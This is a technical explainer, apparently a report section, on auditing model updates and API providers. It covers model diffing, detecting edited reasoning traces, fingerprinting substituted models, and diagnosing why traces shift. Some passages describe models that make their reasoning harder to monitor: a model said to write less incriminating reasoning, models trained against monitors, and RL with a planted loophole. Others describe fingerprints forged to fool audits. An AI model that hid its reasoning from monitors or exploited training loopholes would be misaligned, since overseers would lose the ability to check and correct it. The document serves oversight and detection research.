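Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, study the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. They keep the base model's MLP and train a small network T, the adapter, to supply what the reasoning model's MLP does differently:

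reasoning MLP(x) ≈ base MLP(x) + T(x)

Only a few of the adapter's features are active on any token, so researchers can inspect them one by one. The detailed analysis covers Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. About 48% of the adapter's features concerned general language, 37% technical content such as mathematics and code, and only 9% related directly to reasoning behaviour.

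The researchers traced hesitation, such as writing "wait", to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these from the adapter more than halved response length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses but slightly reduced its accuracy.

The size of a shift in dependency graphs is a poor guide to how much training took place. Since "wait" often introduces a check or a new approach, a small internal change could greatly alter a graph, while much larger changes might barely show. Removing all the reasoning features shortened the average response from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the general language features lowered accuracy by nearly as much, 2.7 points, but shortened responses only half as much.

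Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds and, for each kind, found a direction in the base model's hidden states that prompts it to write that kind of step. The base model then wrote the answer. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers added the direction for the kind of step it was taking. They measured success as

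gap recovered = (rebuilt accuracy − base accuracy) ÷ (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy)

For four models trained with RL, the rebuilt versions recovered about 76% of the gap on average, although the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 11%. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation adds new ones. The RL models also did better when the researchers compared models of the same size, but all four came from one project, so other differences between the two groups could contribute to the result. A low score could also mean that the steering directions were poor.

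If this conclusion holds more widely, RL should mainly change which steps follow which, while distillation should also add unfamiliar kinds of step. That agrees with the earlier finding that RL models kept using much the same clusters of sentences. Engineers with the weights could try the same reconstruction on an update that the supplier describes as RL. A very low recovery would be a reason to ask whether the training also included another model's traces, though not proof, since no study has used this measure to detect undisclosed training.

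### Traces edited after the model wrote them

Someone can edit a trace without altering the model, and comparing weights would not reveal this. Engineers could ask the model whether its reasoning has been changed, but models are poor at noticing. Napa, Singh and colleagues (*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on science, general knowledge and competition mathematics. They edited half of the traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They warned the models that someone might have edited their traces and asked whether anyone had.

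In one condition, the models judged finished traces for tampering. The researchers had deleted the second half, replaced the whole trace with another model's, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Accuracy was usually only modestly above 50%, and the difference was often not significant. On the science and general-knowledge questions, most results were no better than chance, even when half the trace was missing. In the other condition, the researchers edited the first half of a trace and let the model continue from there. Accuracy was similar or worse. In early trials without a warning, it was at chance.

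The models spotted edits to other models' traces about as well as edits to their own. They apparently weren't recognising their own style, so the engineers would lose little by having a different model check for edits.

The researchers then told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to find it. On general-knowledge questions, the models located the irrelevant sentence between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or reworded step, accuracy was in the low single digits. The rainforest sentence was also unusually easy to spot. When the researchers inserted a sentence that concerned the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, the models' accuracy at detecting an edit fell below 50%.

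#### Whether premise edges would reveal an edit

Napa and colleagues didn't draw dependency graphs, so this part is inference. In a premise graph, a deletion might leave a later step relying on a missing premise. The pens trace shows which edits would do this.

| Edit to the pens trace | Likely effect on its premise graph |
|---|---|
| Delete step 2, which finds 4 groups | Step 3 uses a 4 with no source |
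| Delete steps 4 and 5, which check the answer | No visible gap, because the answer still follows from step 3 |
| Insert a sentence about the rainforest | One step has no edges |
| Reword step 3 | None |
| Replace the trace with another model's | No gap |

Checking premise edges would therefore catch some deletions that the models missed, but not rewordings or complete replacements. It would also miss the removal of checks and expressions of doubt, which a dishonest intermediary might most want to delete. Later steps often don't rely on these passages, so cutting them leaves no step missing a premise.

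In one successful detection in the study, Kimi K2.5 identified a gap in a trace that discussed answer options A to G and then I, and correctly concluded that someone had removed the discussion of H. A premise graph would show this gap only if its annotator expected the conclusion to rely on every option.

Unedited traces have gaps too, because models skip obvious steps and annotators miss edges. If an annotator reports a missing premise for 2% of the steps in an unedited trace, a trace of 144 steps would have about 2.9 apparent gaps, and one more would be hard to notice. Consistent editing would be easier to detect over many traces. If an intermediary made one deletion in every trace and each deletion left a gap, the engineers could detect the rise to 3.9 with about 55 traces from the intermediary and 55 directly from the supplier, assuming that gaps occur independently. If only half of the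 deletions left a gap, they would need about 200 from each.

Token probabilities might give a sharper test. The engineers could feed the trace back to the model that supposedly wrote it and look for sentences to which the model assigns unusually low probability. These may include reworded sentences and sentences just after a cut. This method is also untested, and unedited traces sometimes contain unlikely sentences too. A supplier could avoid the problem by digitally signing each trace, which would expose any later change to the text, including changes that leave the graph intact.

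### What graphs add, with and without the weights

If the engineers have the weights, they should usually start with model diffing, because it can find the affected topic and needs no annotated traces. Graphs become useful once the engineers know which topic to examine. If diffing identifies invoices, for example, graphs from matched prompts can show whether the new version still bases its approvals on the figures.

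Dependency graphs might also detect broad retraining that diffing on web text misses, but no study has compared the two approaches on the same models.

Without the weights, the engineers can still use raw traces to look for a broad change such as distillation. The traces can show that the model's habits changed, but probably not whose traces it learned from. A narrow change is harder to detect because the engineers must find the prompts that trigger it, and graphs from ordinary problems don't help them do so. Once they have those prompts, the answers alone will often reveal the behaviour. Graphs are most useful when the answers haven't changed but the reasoning has, as when a model approves the same invoices as before but no longer checks the totals.

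## Recognising a substituted model

A customer who pays for a named model sees only the returned text. That text may come from the model's developer, a company that hosts an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), or a gateway that forwards requests to other services. Any of these providers could substitute a cheaper model, so the customer wants to know whether the named model wrote the answers.

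Some unofficial resellers seem to substitute one model for another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a survey of these resellers in which about 46% of endpoints (the addresses that receive customers' requests) failed a fingerprint check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Unusual settings could also cause a failed check, so a failure doesn't prove fraud.

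### Whether reasoning habits identify a model

*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao et al., 2025) tested whether a model can be identified from its reasoning trace when there are two candidates. In its method, LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), a language model reads two traces on the same question, one from each model, and names the features that distinguish them. It then labels those features in other traces, and a simple classifier learns to predict which model wrote each trace from the labels. When the classifier gets a trace wrong, the language model looks for more features.

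The researchers compared 12 open-weight models on 24,444 traces from science, mathematics and coding problems. LOT was 80–100% accurate when two models differed substantially in size, family or specialism, where guessing would score 50%. Some models had habits that were easy to recognise. Seed-Coder, which learned to reason on coding data, tried to solve 20% of the mathematics problems by writing a Python function. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the requested format.

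A reseller might prefer to substitute a close relative of the named model because the change is harder to notice. LOT separated Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B with 80–93% accuracy, but accuracy fell as the smaller model got closer in size. The pair most like an ordinary update is DS-Qwen-14B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which Nvidia researchers made by training DS-Qwen-14B with RL. The table shows LOT's accuracy on this pair when the classifier was given only which habits appeared in a trace, and when it was also given how often each appeared.

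| Problems | Which habits appear | How often they appear |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 58% | 90% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 53% | 80% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 62% | 65% |
| CRUXEVAL (code) | 83% | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 86% | 95% |

With frequencies, the average over the five sets is 84%, slightly higher than when AceReason is compared with two more distant relatives in the Qwen family, QwQ-32B (80%) and Qwen3-14B (82%). Apparently, RL alone can make a model as recognisable as a different training history does.

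On science and mathematics, the two models had nearly the same habits and differed mainly in how often they used them. This partly fits the earlier finding that RL models kept using much the same kinds of sentence, although in that study the frequencies also changed little. Trace length could again explain some of the difference, since Chen and colleagues report no word-count baseline. The AIME figure is also imprecise because it comes from 30 test traces, so 80% means 24 correct.

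A customer can combine evidence from many traces by majority vote. If one model writes all the answers and LOT classifies each trace correctly 65% of the time, a vote over 51 independent traces would be right about 99% of the time. But LOT always chooses between two known candidates, even if the reseller used a third model. The customer therefore can't infer from LOT's accuracy how often it would wrongly flag an honest service.

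An older method, *CoTSRF* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025), used reasoning as a fingerprint for proving ownership. The researchers prompted three 7-billion-parameter chat models to work step by step, then trained a neural network to give similar outputs for responses from the same model and different outputs for responses from different models. The method recognised 98.8–100% of copies and never mistook one of the other two models for a copy. The network processed whole responses, so it may have learned each model's wording as much as its reasoning.

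The paper states its decision rule backwards. It says a suspect model is a copy if its divergence from the original is at or above a threshold, but in the results copies have divergences between 0.8 and 8.9, other models have divergences above 150, and the thresholds lie in between.

### Why dependency graphs look so alike

*ReasoningFlow* seems to offer contrary evidence. It compared five models by counting each combination of premise-edge type and the kinds of step the edge connects, such as reasoning followed by a plan to verify it. The graphs clustered by task more than by model, which is another reason to compare models only on the same prompts. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.010, although they started from different base models. Between two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, it was 0.083.

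The two studies measure different things. If Seed-Coder writes a Python function where another model does algebra, LOT can identify that habit, but a graph may show the same chain of inferences for both. LOT also searches for the features that distinguish a particular pair of models, while *ReasoningFlow* uses one fixed list of relations for every model. Neither study applied both methods to the same pair, so this explanation is an inference. The closest comparison in LOT is between QwQ-32B and AceReason, which descends from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the accuracy for that pair was 73–87%.

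A divergence of 0.010 can also become detectable over many observations. Two coins that land heads 44% and 56% of the time have about the same divergence, using logarithms to base 2. One flip barely helps to tell them apart, but the number of heads in 300 flips identifies the coin about 98% of the time. A long trace has hundreds of edges. They carry some information, though less than independent flips would, because edges are correlated and annotations contain errors. *ReasoningFlow* therefore doesn't rule out identifying a model from many graphs.

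### Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning

*CoTSRF* is an example of the fingerprints mentioned in the first section, which survive fine-tuning and so can't be used to detect it. Ren's group fine-tuned Llama 2 for up to 6,400 steps using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and the fingerprint still matched every copy.

The rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues, described below, has the opposite property. When the researchers fine-tuned two small models on 500 examples, the test detected a change within the first pass through the data. Using both kinds of test would narrow the possibilities.

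| Stable fingerprint | Sensitive test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| matches | finds no difference | the named model, or a change too small to detect |
| matches | finds a difference | a fine-tuned or quantised version, or different settings |
| doesn't match | finds a difference | another model |
| doesn't match | finds no difference | one of the tests is probably wrong |

A determined provider could defeat the first column. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a fine-tuned weaker model imitated another model's fingerprint well enough to fool an audit.

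### Cheaper tests of the answers

Most tests for substitution use only the model's answers, not its reasoning trace. One of them, model equality testing, collects several completions of each prompt from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model. It compares the two sets with a kernel test like the one described earlier, in which two completions are similar if they have the same tokens in the same positions. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

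Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried model equality testing and other tests against providers that were trying to avoid detection. They mixed completions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with completions from its 8-bit quantised version. When the quantised version wrote 20% of the completions, model equality testing flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags an honest service. Text classifiers distinguished full-precision models from quantised ones no better than chance, although earlier research had found them about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Quantisation is a much subtler change than swapping in another model, so these results show how the tests perform near the limit of what they can detect.

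Comparing log probabilities was more sensitive, but many services don't supply them. Cai and colleagues considered secure hardware the strongest option, because it can prove which weights are running. In their trial it reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. But customers depend on the provider to install the hardware and offer the proof.

Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only one response per prompt from the service. The customer uses a trusted copy of the model to generate 100 responses to the same prompt. The copy then scores every response, including the service's, by how far down its list of likely next tokens the chosen tokens were, on a logarithmic scale. If the service's response scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. When the service runs the same model, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many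 prompts. A different model tends to choose tokens that the copy considers less likely, so its ranks cluster near 1.

The test uses ordinary prompts, which makes it hard for a provider to recognise an audit and send those requests to the real model. It detected most full replacements and hidden jailbreak instructions, but neither it nor model equality testing could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

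Zhu's group also found a harmless difference that looked like substitution. Model equality testing raised an alarm every time on one service's version of Mistral because the service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character. When the researchers restored the space, the test's alarm rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test had raised an alarm only 19% of the time even with the space missing.

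### Allowing for honest differences

The missing space is one of many legitimate differences between services. Providers choose their own temperature, system prompt, numerical precision and penalties for repeated words, and rarely document these choices. When Zhang and colleagues used their audit, IRIS, to compare providers of the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute the differences to quantisation and to the low-level software that runs the model. The outputs did differ, but a customer who took every flag as evidence of substitution would have accused nearly all the providers.

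A standard test asks whether the service matches one reference setup. A test with a composite null hypothesis asks whether it matches any setup on a list of acceptable ones, and its false-alarm rate has to stay low for every setup on the list. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test of this kind for open-weight models. It relies on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. For each response, a local copy of the named model computes

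z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a response has a total surprisal of 42, and the model's own responses would average 24 with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is then 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6, which is very unusual for text that the model wrote itself. The test has four steps:

1. Collect one response from the service for each prompt.
2. Find the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero. This absorbs differences in settings that affect all the responses together.
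3. Count the responses that still score above 3.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, simulate honest audits under each of 16 to 19 acceptable setups, find the count that 95% of them don't exceed, and use the largest of these counts.

Mei and colleagues tested 26 ordinary endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, below their limit of 10%. They then built mixtures in which a substitute wrote some of the responses and a local copy of the named model wrote the rest. The table shows how often 200 requests revealed a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, with each service's default settings and responses of up to 400 tokens.

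| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

API-TAIL caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. An audit cost less than 16 cents in service charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Its clearest failure is in the bottom row, where doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help, so a customer can't count on detecting a previous release served under different settings.

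The list of acceptable setups determines which endpoints count as honest. Removing word penalties from the list raised the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint to 26.9% on short responses. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt raised an alarm in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of those with longer responses, although it was probably running the right model. But a broad list makes substitution harder to detect. With the same list, model equality testing and the rank-based test detected none of the 10% mixtures in the main comparison.

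Nobody has built a composite null for dependency graphs. To build one, the engineers could run their reference model at several temperatures, precisions and reasoning-effort levels, with and without a system prompt, and record how much each graph statistic changes. A difference in the service's graphs would count as evidence of substitution only if it were larger than all of these changes.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

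A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by substituting only some of the answers. If a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, the average of any statistic becomes

mixed average = (1 − ε) × named model's average + ε × substitute's average

With ε at 10%, the average shifts a tenth as far as it would under full substitution. The number of traces needed to detect a shift scales with the inverse square of its size, so it rises roughly a hundredfold.

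In the earlier example, detecting a rise from 0.40 to 0.46 in the probability that a check follows a calculation took 123 traces from each model. If the substitute wrote only 10% of the traces, the probability would rise to 0.406, and the customer would need about 12,000 traces each from the service and the reference model. Annotating all their premise edges at $2 a trace would cost about $48,000. Detecting the reseller in the first section, who reroutes a third of requests, would take about nine times as many traces as detecting full substitution.

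Variation between acceptable settings can make a substituted model impossible to detect at any sample size. Suppose those settings alone can move this probability by 0.03. A substitute that moves it by 0.06 would stand out if it answered every request, but if it answered only 10% of them, the average would move by 0.006, well within the acceptable range.

#### Counting unusual responses

API-TAIL needs far fewer requests because it counts individual responses that look unusual. In its test with 200 requests and 10% substitution, about 20 responses came from the substitute. For the longer Qwen responses, six unusual ones were enough to raise an alarm.

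Zhang and colleagues explain how the number of requests this approach needs depends on the share sent to the substitute. Suppose the named model never writes a certain kind of response and the substitute writes it 60% of the time. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, each request has a 6% chance of producing such a response, so 49 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% go to the substitute, the customer needs about 500 requests. A tenfold drop in the share therefore requires about ten times as many requests, whereas a test based on averages would need a hundred times as many.

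Their audit, IRIS, asks the service for random digits or coin flips. Models have characteristic biases when they try to be random, and a classifier learns these from the named model and from likely substitutes. IRIS can also estimate the rerouted share:

ε = (f − a) ÷ (q − a)

Here f is the share of the service's responses that look unusual, a is the share expected from the named model, and q is the share expected from the substitute. If these are 7%, 1% and 61%, an estimated 10% of responses come from the substitute. When the probes could separate the two models well enough, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. Its estimates were within 4 percentage points of the true share when it had learned to recognise the substitute. However, a provider could easily spot requests for coin flips and send them all to the real model.

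Reasoning habits might work in a similar way. Suppose a LOT classifier labels 90% of each model's traces correctly. It would attribute 10% of an honest service's traces to the substitute, compared with 18% for a service that used the substitute for 10% of its traces. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take about 290 traces from the service and 290 from the reference model, far fewer than the 12,000 needed for the average of a single transition. With 65% accuracy, it would take about 4,000. No study has tried LOT on such mixtures, and the calculation assumes that the customer knows which substitute to look for.

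### The right model with less reasoning

A provider can also save money by using the named model but telling it to reason less. Tests for substitution don't check for this. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents an audit called SWAP to detect it.

SWAP sends each problem to the service twice in random order, once with the reasoning effort the customer pays for and once with a lower effort, and a program marks both answers. If the service secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one. Ignoring ties, the paid-effort answer would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. SWAP certifies the service once the paid-effort answers have won often enough, so it needs no reference model and doesn't rely on the service's reported token counts.

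The researchers could certify 20 of the 27 models they tried, in one case with 14 requests. On a gateway they controlled, they certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of those that reduced the effort. They then audited seven commercial gateways, and six failed on at least one model. Some gateways had increased the effort instead, which earns them more when customers pay by the token.

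A win shows only that the service treated the two requests differently. If a gateway cut "max" effort to "medium", the "max" request could still beat one at "low", so customers should compare with the next level down where they can. They should also test the effort level before they interpret dependency graphs, because a model that reasons less may write fewer checks and look like a different model.

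### When structure is worth its cost

If the named model has open weights, a test like API-TAIL is a better starting point than dependency graphs. Annotating premise edges for 200 traces would cost about $400, more than 2,000 times what API-TAIL's requests cost, and no study shows that the graphs would identify the model more reliably. If the model is closed and the service returns only summaries of its reasoning, the customer can't draw reliable graphs, but can still send random-string probes and compare the responses with those from the developer's own service.

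Reasoning structure is more useful to a customer who has no weights but has kept raw traces from a period when they trusted the service. They could send the same prompts again and compare recurring patterns in the old and new traces, starting with the step labels, which take less work to produce. This would work best if the suspected substitute now answers most of their requests.

Trace structure might also help detect substitutes closely related to the original model, such as the previous release that API-TAIL missed. LOT's results for AceReason and its parent suggest that closely related models can reason in noticeably different ways, but nobody has tested whether traces reveal a substitute that the answers don't.

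## Finding the cause of an alarm

Suppose the test raises an alarm because the new version checks its work more often than the old one. The engineers now know that the text they receive has changed, but a different temperature, a hidden system prompt or a cheaper server could have the same effect as a change in training. Before they accuse the supplier, they need to rule out such causes and work out how often an alarm like this one is correct.

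### The order of checks

The engineers should start with their own measurement, because an error there would distort every later check.

1. Repeat the measurement with new traces from both versions, on prompts they held back.
2. Run the reference model again today, and compare it with its own stored traces.
3. Give the annotator some stored traces a second time, and compare the new graphs with the old ones.
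4. Change one setting of the reference model at a time, and see whether any change reproduces the shift.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses similar logic for a different purpose. It describes a chain of five conditions that must hold before anyone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. One failure can set off several warnings, so the first unmet condition in the chain shows where the problem began.

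Repeating the test on fresh prompts rules out only chance as the cause of an alarm. If the test has a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged model that fails it by chance has a 5% chance of failing again, but the same model running on a server at lower precision would probably fail both times.

The second and third checks matter most when the comparison uses stored traces, as a weekly monitor might. Here are made-up results for a reference model first measured in March.

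| Traces | Date of annotation | Checks per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, from March | March | 10.0 |
| Reference model, from March | today | 11.0 |
| Reference model, from today | today | 11.2 |
| New version, from today | today | 14.0 |

The total rise is 4.0 checks. The first two rows use identical text, so the 1.0 difference between them comes from the annotator. Changes in how the service runs the reference model account for another 0.2, which could be noise. The remaining 2.8 comes from the update, or from a setting that applies only to the new version.

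If the supplier has retired the old version, the second check is impossible. Rerunning another unchanged model from the same service is a partial substitute, since a change to shared software would probably affect both models.

If a setting reproduces the shift in the fourth check, it is a plausible cause, and the engineers can ask the supplier about it. If no single setting reproduces the shift, two together might. For example, lower precision can lengthen traces until they reach a token limit that had not affected them before.

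### Harmless causes and their controls

| Cause | Likely effect on the traces | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | more or fewer changes of direction | set it explicitly, and confirm that the service obeys it |
| Reasoning effort | more or fewer steps and checks | run the reference model at every level |
| System prompt | almost any habit | send the same prompt to both versions, and try likely hidden prompts on the reference model |
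| Token limit | traces with no conclusion | raise the limit, and count the traces that reach it |
| Quantisation | more hesitation and branching | run the reference model at lower precision |
| Task mix | different transitions | give both versions the same problems |
| New summariser | almost any change | compare reasoning-token counts, and look for the same change in other models |

#### Quantisation and token limits

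Quantisation has the best-measured effect on reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) used several methods to store five reasoning models at lower precision, then tested them on mathematics, coding and science problems. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Precision | Accuracy | Average tokens |
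|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| 3-bit weights (GPTQ) | 71.6% | 6,800 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache (FlatQuant) | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| 3-bit weights (AWQ) | 47.0% | 23,400 |

The ratio of hesitation and branching words, such as "wait" and "alternatively", to mathematical or formatting tokens also rose from 0.57 to 1.15 under 3-bit AWQ. Errors in which the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it rose from 19 to 139. A dependency graph would probably show these changes as extra branches and fewer steps that lead to the answer, much like the effect of SFT on traces from a teacher that branches often.

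Comparing trace length with accuracy can help the engineers distinguish quantisation from a change in training. Across 28 combinations of model and method, the models that lost the most accuracy tended to lengthen their traces the most (a rank correlation of −0.73). Mild quantisation left both accuracy and trace length nearly unchanged. If the new version's traces are much longer but its test scores are the same, quantisation alone is an unlikely explanation. This comparison is less informative for large models, since a 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points of accuracy on average even under 3-bit AWQ.

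A token limit can hide part of such a change. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that a Kimi model with its running memory stored in a simple 4-bit format averaged about 63,400 tokens on AIME problems, with a limit of 65,536. Most of its traces must have ended at or near the limit, so the average understates how long they would have become. A trace that is cut off never reaches an answer, so none of its steps leads to one. If the share of steps leading to the answer averages 80% and a new limit cuts off 10% of traces, the average falls to 72% with no change in reasoning.

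*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks several simple statistics that expose this problem, including the share of traces that reach the limit, the share that close their reasoning properly, the position of the first answer and the share that fall into repetitive loops. The engineers could compute all of these before drawing any graphs.

#### Temperature and effort

Temperature changes the probability of each possible next token. If pᵢ is a token's probability at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

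pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the model is about to write "So", with a probability of 90%, or "Wait", with 10%. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of "Wait" falls to 2.5%. The probability of a digit that the model was already 99.9% sure of barely changes. Lotfi's group found that hesitation words cluster at points where the model is uncertain, so changing the temperature should affect checks and branches more than calculations. This is an inference from the formula, but the engineers can measure the real effect on their reference model.

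Effort settings are easy to mismatch because there are so many. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), the GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes, each with about five or six effort levels. Fixing the level may not fix the amount of reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that under Anthropic's adaptive setting, the model decides for each request whether to think and how much. A lower level can also look like concealment. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* tested models across effort levels and found that longer reasoning was generally easier for a monitor to use, so a model that reasons less may reveal less without trying to hide anything.

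Providers can change the words in a reasoning trace without training the model. Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 tokens associated with overthinking, which shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy. A provider that did this to save money would appear to have trained its model to check less.

#### Prompts and tasks

Added instructions can lengthen or shorten a model's output. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested added guidance that encouraged some sequences of steps and discouraged others. DeepSeek-R1-0528's average output on debugging problems grew from 4,500 tokens to 6,600, while GLM-5.1's output on code generation shrank from 16,500 to 12,900. Accuracy rose in both cases. The study doesn't report whether the models adopted the suggested sequences, but a 47% increase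 in length would by itself change several graph statistics.

The same study, dated October 2026, shows that the task strongly shapes a trace. The researchers collected 3,376 traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model distilled from it, on four kinds of coding problem. Language models labeled the text with eight kinds of action, such as understanding the problem, designing a solution and verifying it. These labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

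Each task had its own typical route:

- When writing a new program, the models tended to understand the problem, design a solution, plan the code and then verify it.
- When predicting a program's output, they went from understanding to repeated checking and reflection.
- When debugging, they proposed a fix, wrote it and checked again.
- When translating between programming languages, they worked out what the original did before designing and writing the new version.

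For DeepSeek-R1-0528, the first route appeared in 91.4% of traces from code generation and 17.0% of traces from the other tasks. Suppose code generation rises from a quarter of requests to half, while the mix of the other tasks stays the same. The share of traces with this route then rises from 35.6% to 54.2%, even though the model hasn't changed. With 500 traces in each sample, this difference is about six standard errors.

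Giving both versions the same problems rules out a difference in the problems as the cause of an alarm. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* similarly relates length and checking to correctness within each question, so that hard questions can't create a false pattern. A monitor that has to use customers' requests can compute its statistics separately for each task and combine them with fixed weights.

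#### Summaries and edited traces

A developer can test a new summariser by running it on stored raw traces. A customer can't do this, but can compare reasoning-token counts and summaries on the same prompts over time. If the counts stay the same while the summaries change, the summariser is a likely cause. The summariser is an even more likely cause if summaries from several unrelated models on the same service change on the same day.

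Providers may also edit traces to stop competitors from learning from them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) describes a method that deletes sentences that strongly influence the later reasoning, starting with those that express uncertainty, make plans or check earlier work. The deletion happens after the model has finished, so the final answer stays the same. The resulting graphs would suggest that the model had stopped planning and checking. The engineers could compare the length of the returned text with the reported number of reasoning tokens. A new gap would suggest editing, if the provider still counts the deleted text.

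### A change that outsiders noticed

Outsiders noticed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasoned differently, and OpenAI gave at least a partial explanation. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that, according to safety researchers, the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's written reasoning also contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

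In November, OpenAI researchers published a more general account, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They studied two abilities that make a model harder to oversee through its reasoning. One is solving problems without writing out the steps, which improved as base models became better at predicting text and with some architectural changes. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which RL and training on model-generated data can increase. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do. Their results explain a trend, and Astra's behaviour may have further causes.

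An alarm can also have a harmless cause that the engineers can't reproduce by changing any setting. If the supplier builds a legitimate update on a better base model, the new version may skip steps that the old one had to write down. Its graphs would then contain more answers with no visible derivation, like the second 66666 trace, even if the model never used a loophole. Giving the model harder problems might bring the missing steps back, and the supplier can say whether the base model changed.

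### Matching the shift to a library of known changes

The engineers can also compare the unexplained shift with shifts whose causes they know. To build a library of known shifts, they copy the reference model several times and change each copy in one known way. They might fine-tune one copy on another model's traces, train a second with a planted loophole and quantise a third. They give every copy the same problems and record how far each statistic moves. They need to run each kind of training several times with different random seeds. They can add the settings from the fourth check to the library with little extra work.

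Some recipes for altered models already exist. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors: one after training that compressed its reasoning, one after training against a monitor, and one after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Bakker and Anwar wanted to repair these models, but an investigator could use similar ones as library entries.

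To compare the observed shift with entry c, the engineers can compute

distance to c = √ Σ ((xₖ − μₖ) ÷ sₖ)²

Here xₖ is the observed shift in statistic k, μₖ is the average shift for that entry, and sₖ is the spread between repeated runs. This version treats the statistics as independent, so correlated statistics need one that uses their covariances. In this made-up library, all shifts are in units of s.

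| | Checks | Steps leading to the answer | Length | Distance from observed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher that branches often | +3 | −2 | +3 | 9.4 |
| RL with a planted loophole | −1 | −4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Quantisation | +3 | −3 | +4 | 10.5 |
| Observed shift | −3 | +2 | −3 | |

The classifier should return "none of these", because the observed shift is 7.0 from the nearest entry, RL with a loophole. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, 95% of runs for a listed change fall within 2.8 of its entry. A classifier that had to choose from the list would report RL with a loophole, even if the real cause were an unlisted change such as a penalty on hesitation words.

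Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of four coding tasks a trace came from, using only the pattern of actions in the trace. It was right 77–86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it had the usual limitation of having to choose one of the four tasks, so it would assign a coding task even to a trace about geometry. The engineers can test whether their own classifier avoids this mistake by removing every example of one cause from the library, then measuring how often the classifier answers "none of these" for cases with that cause.

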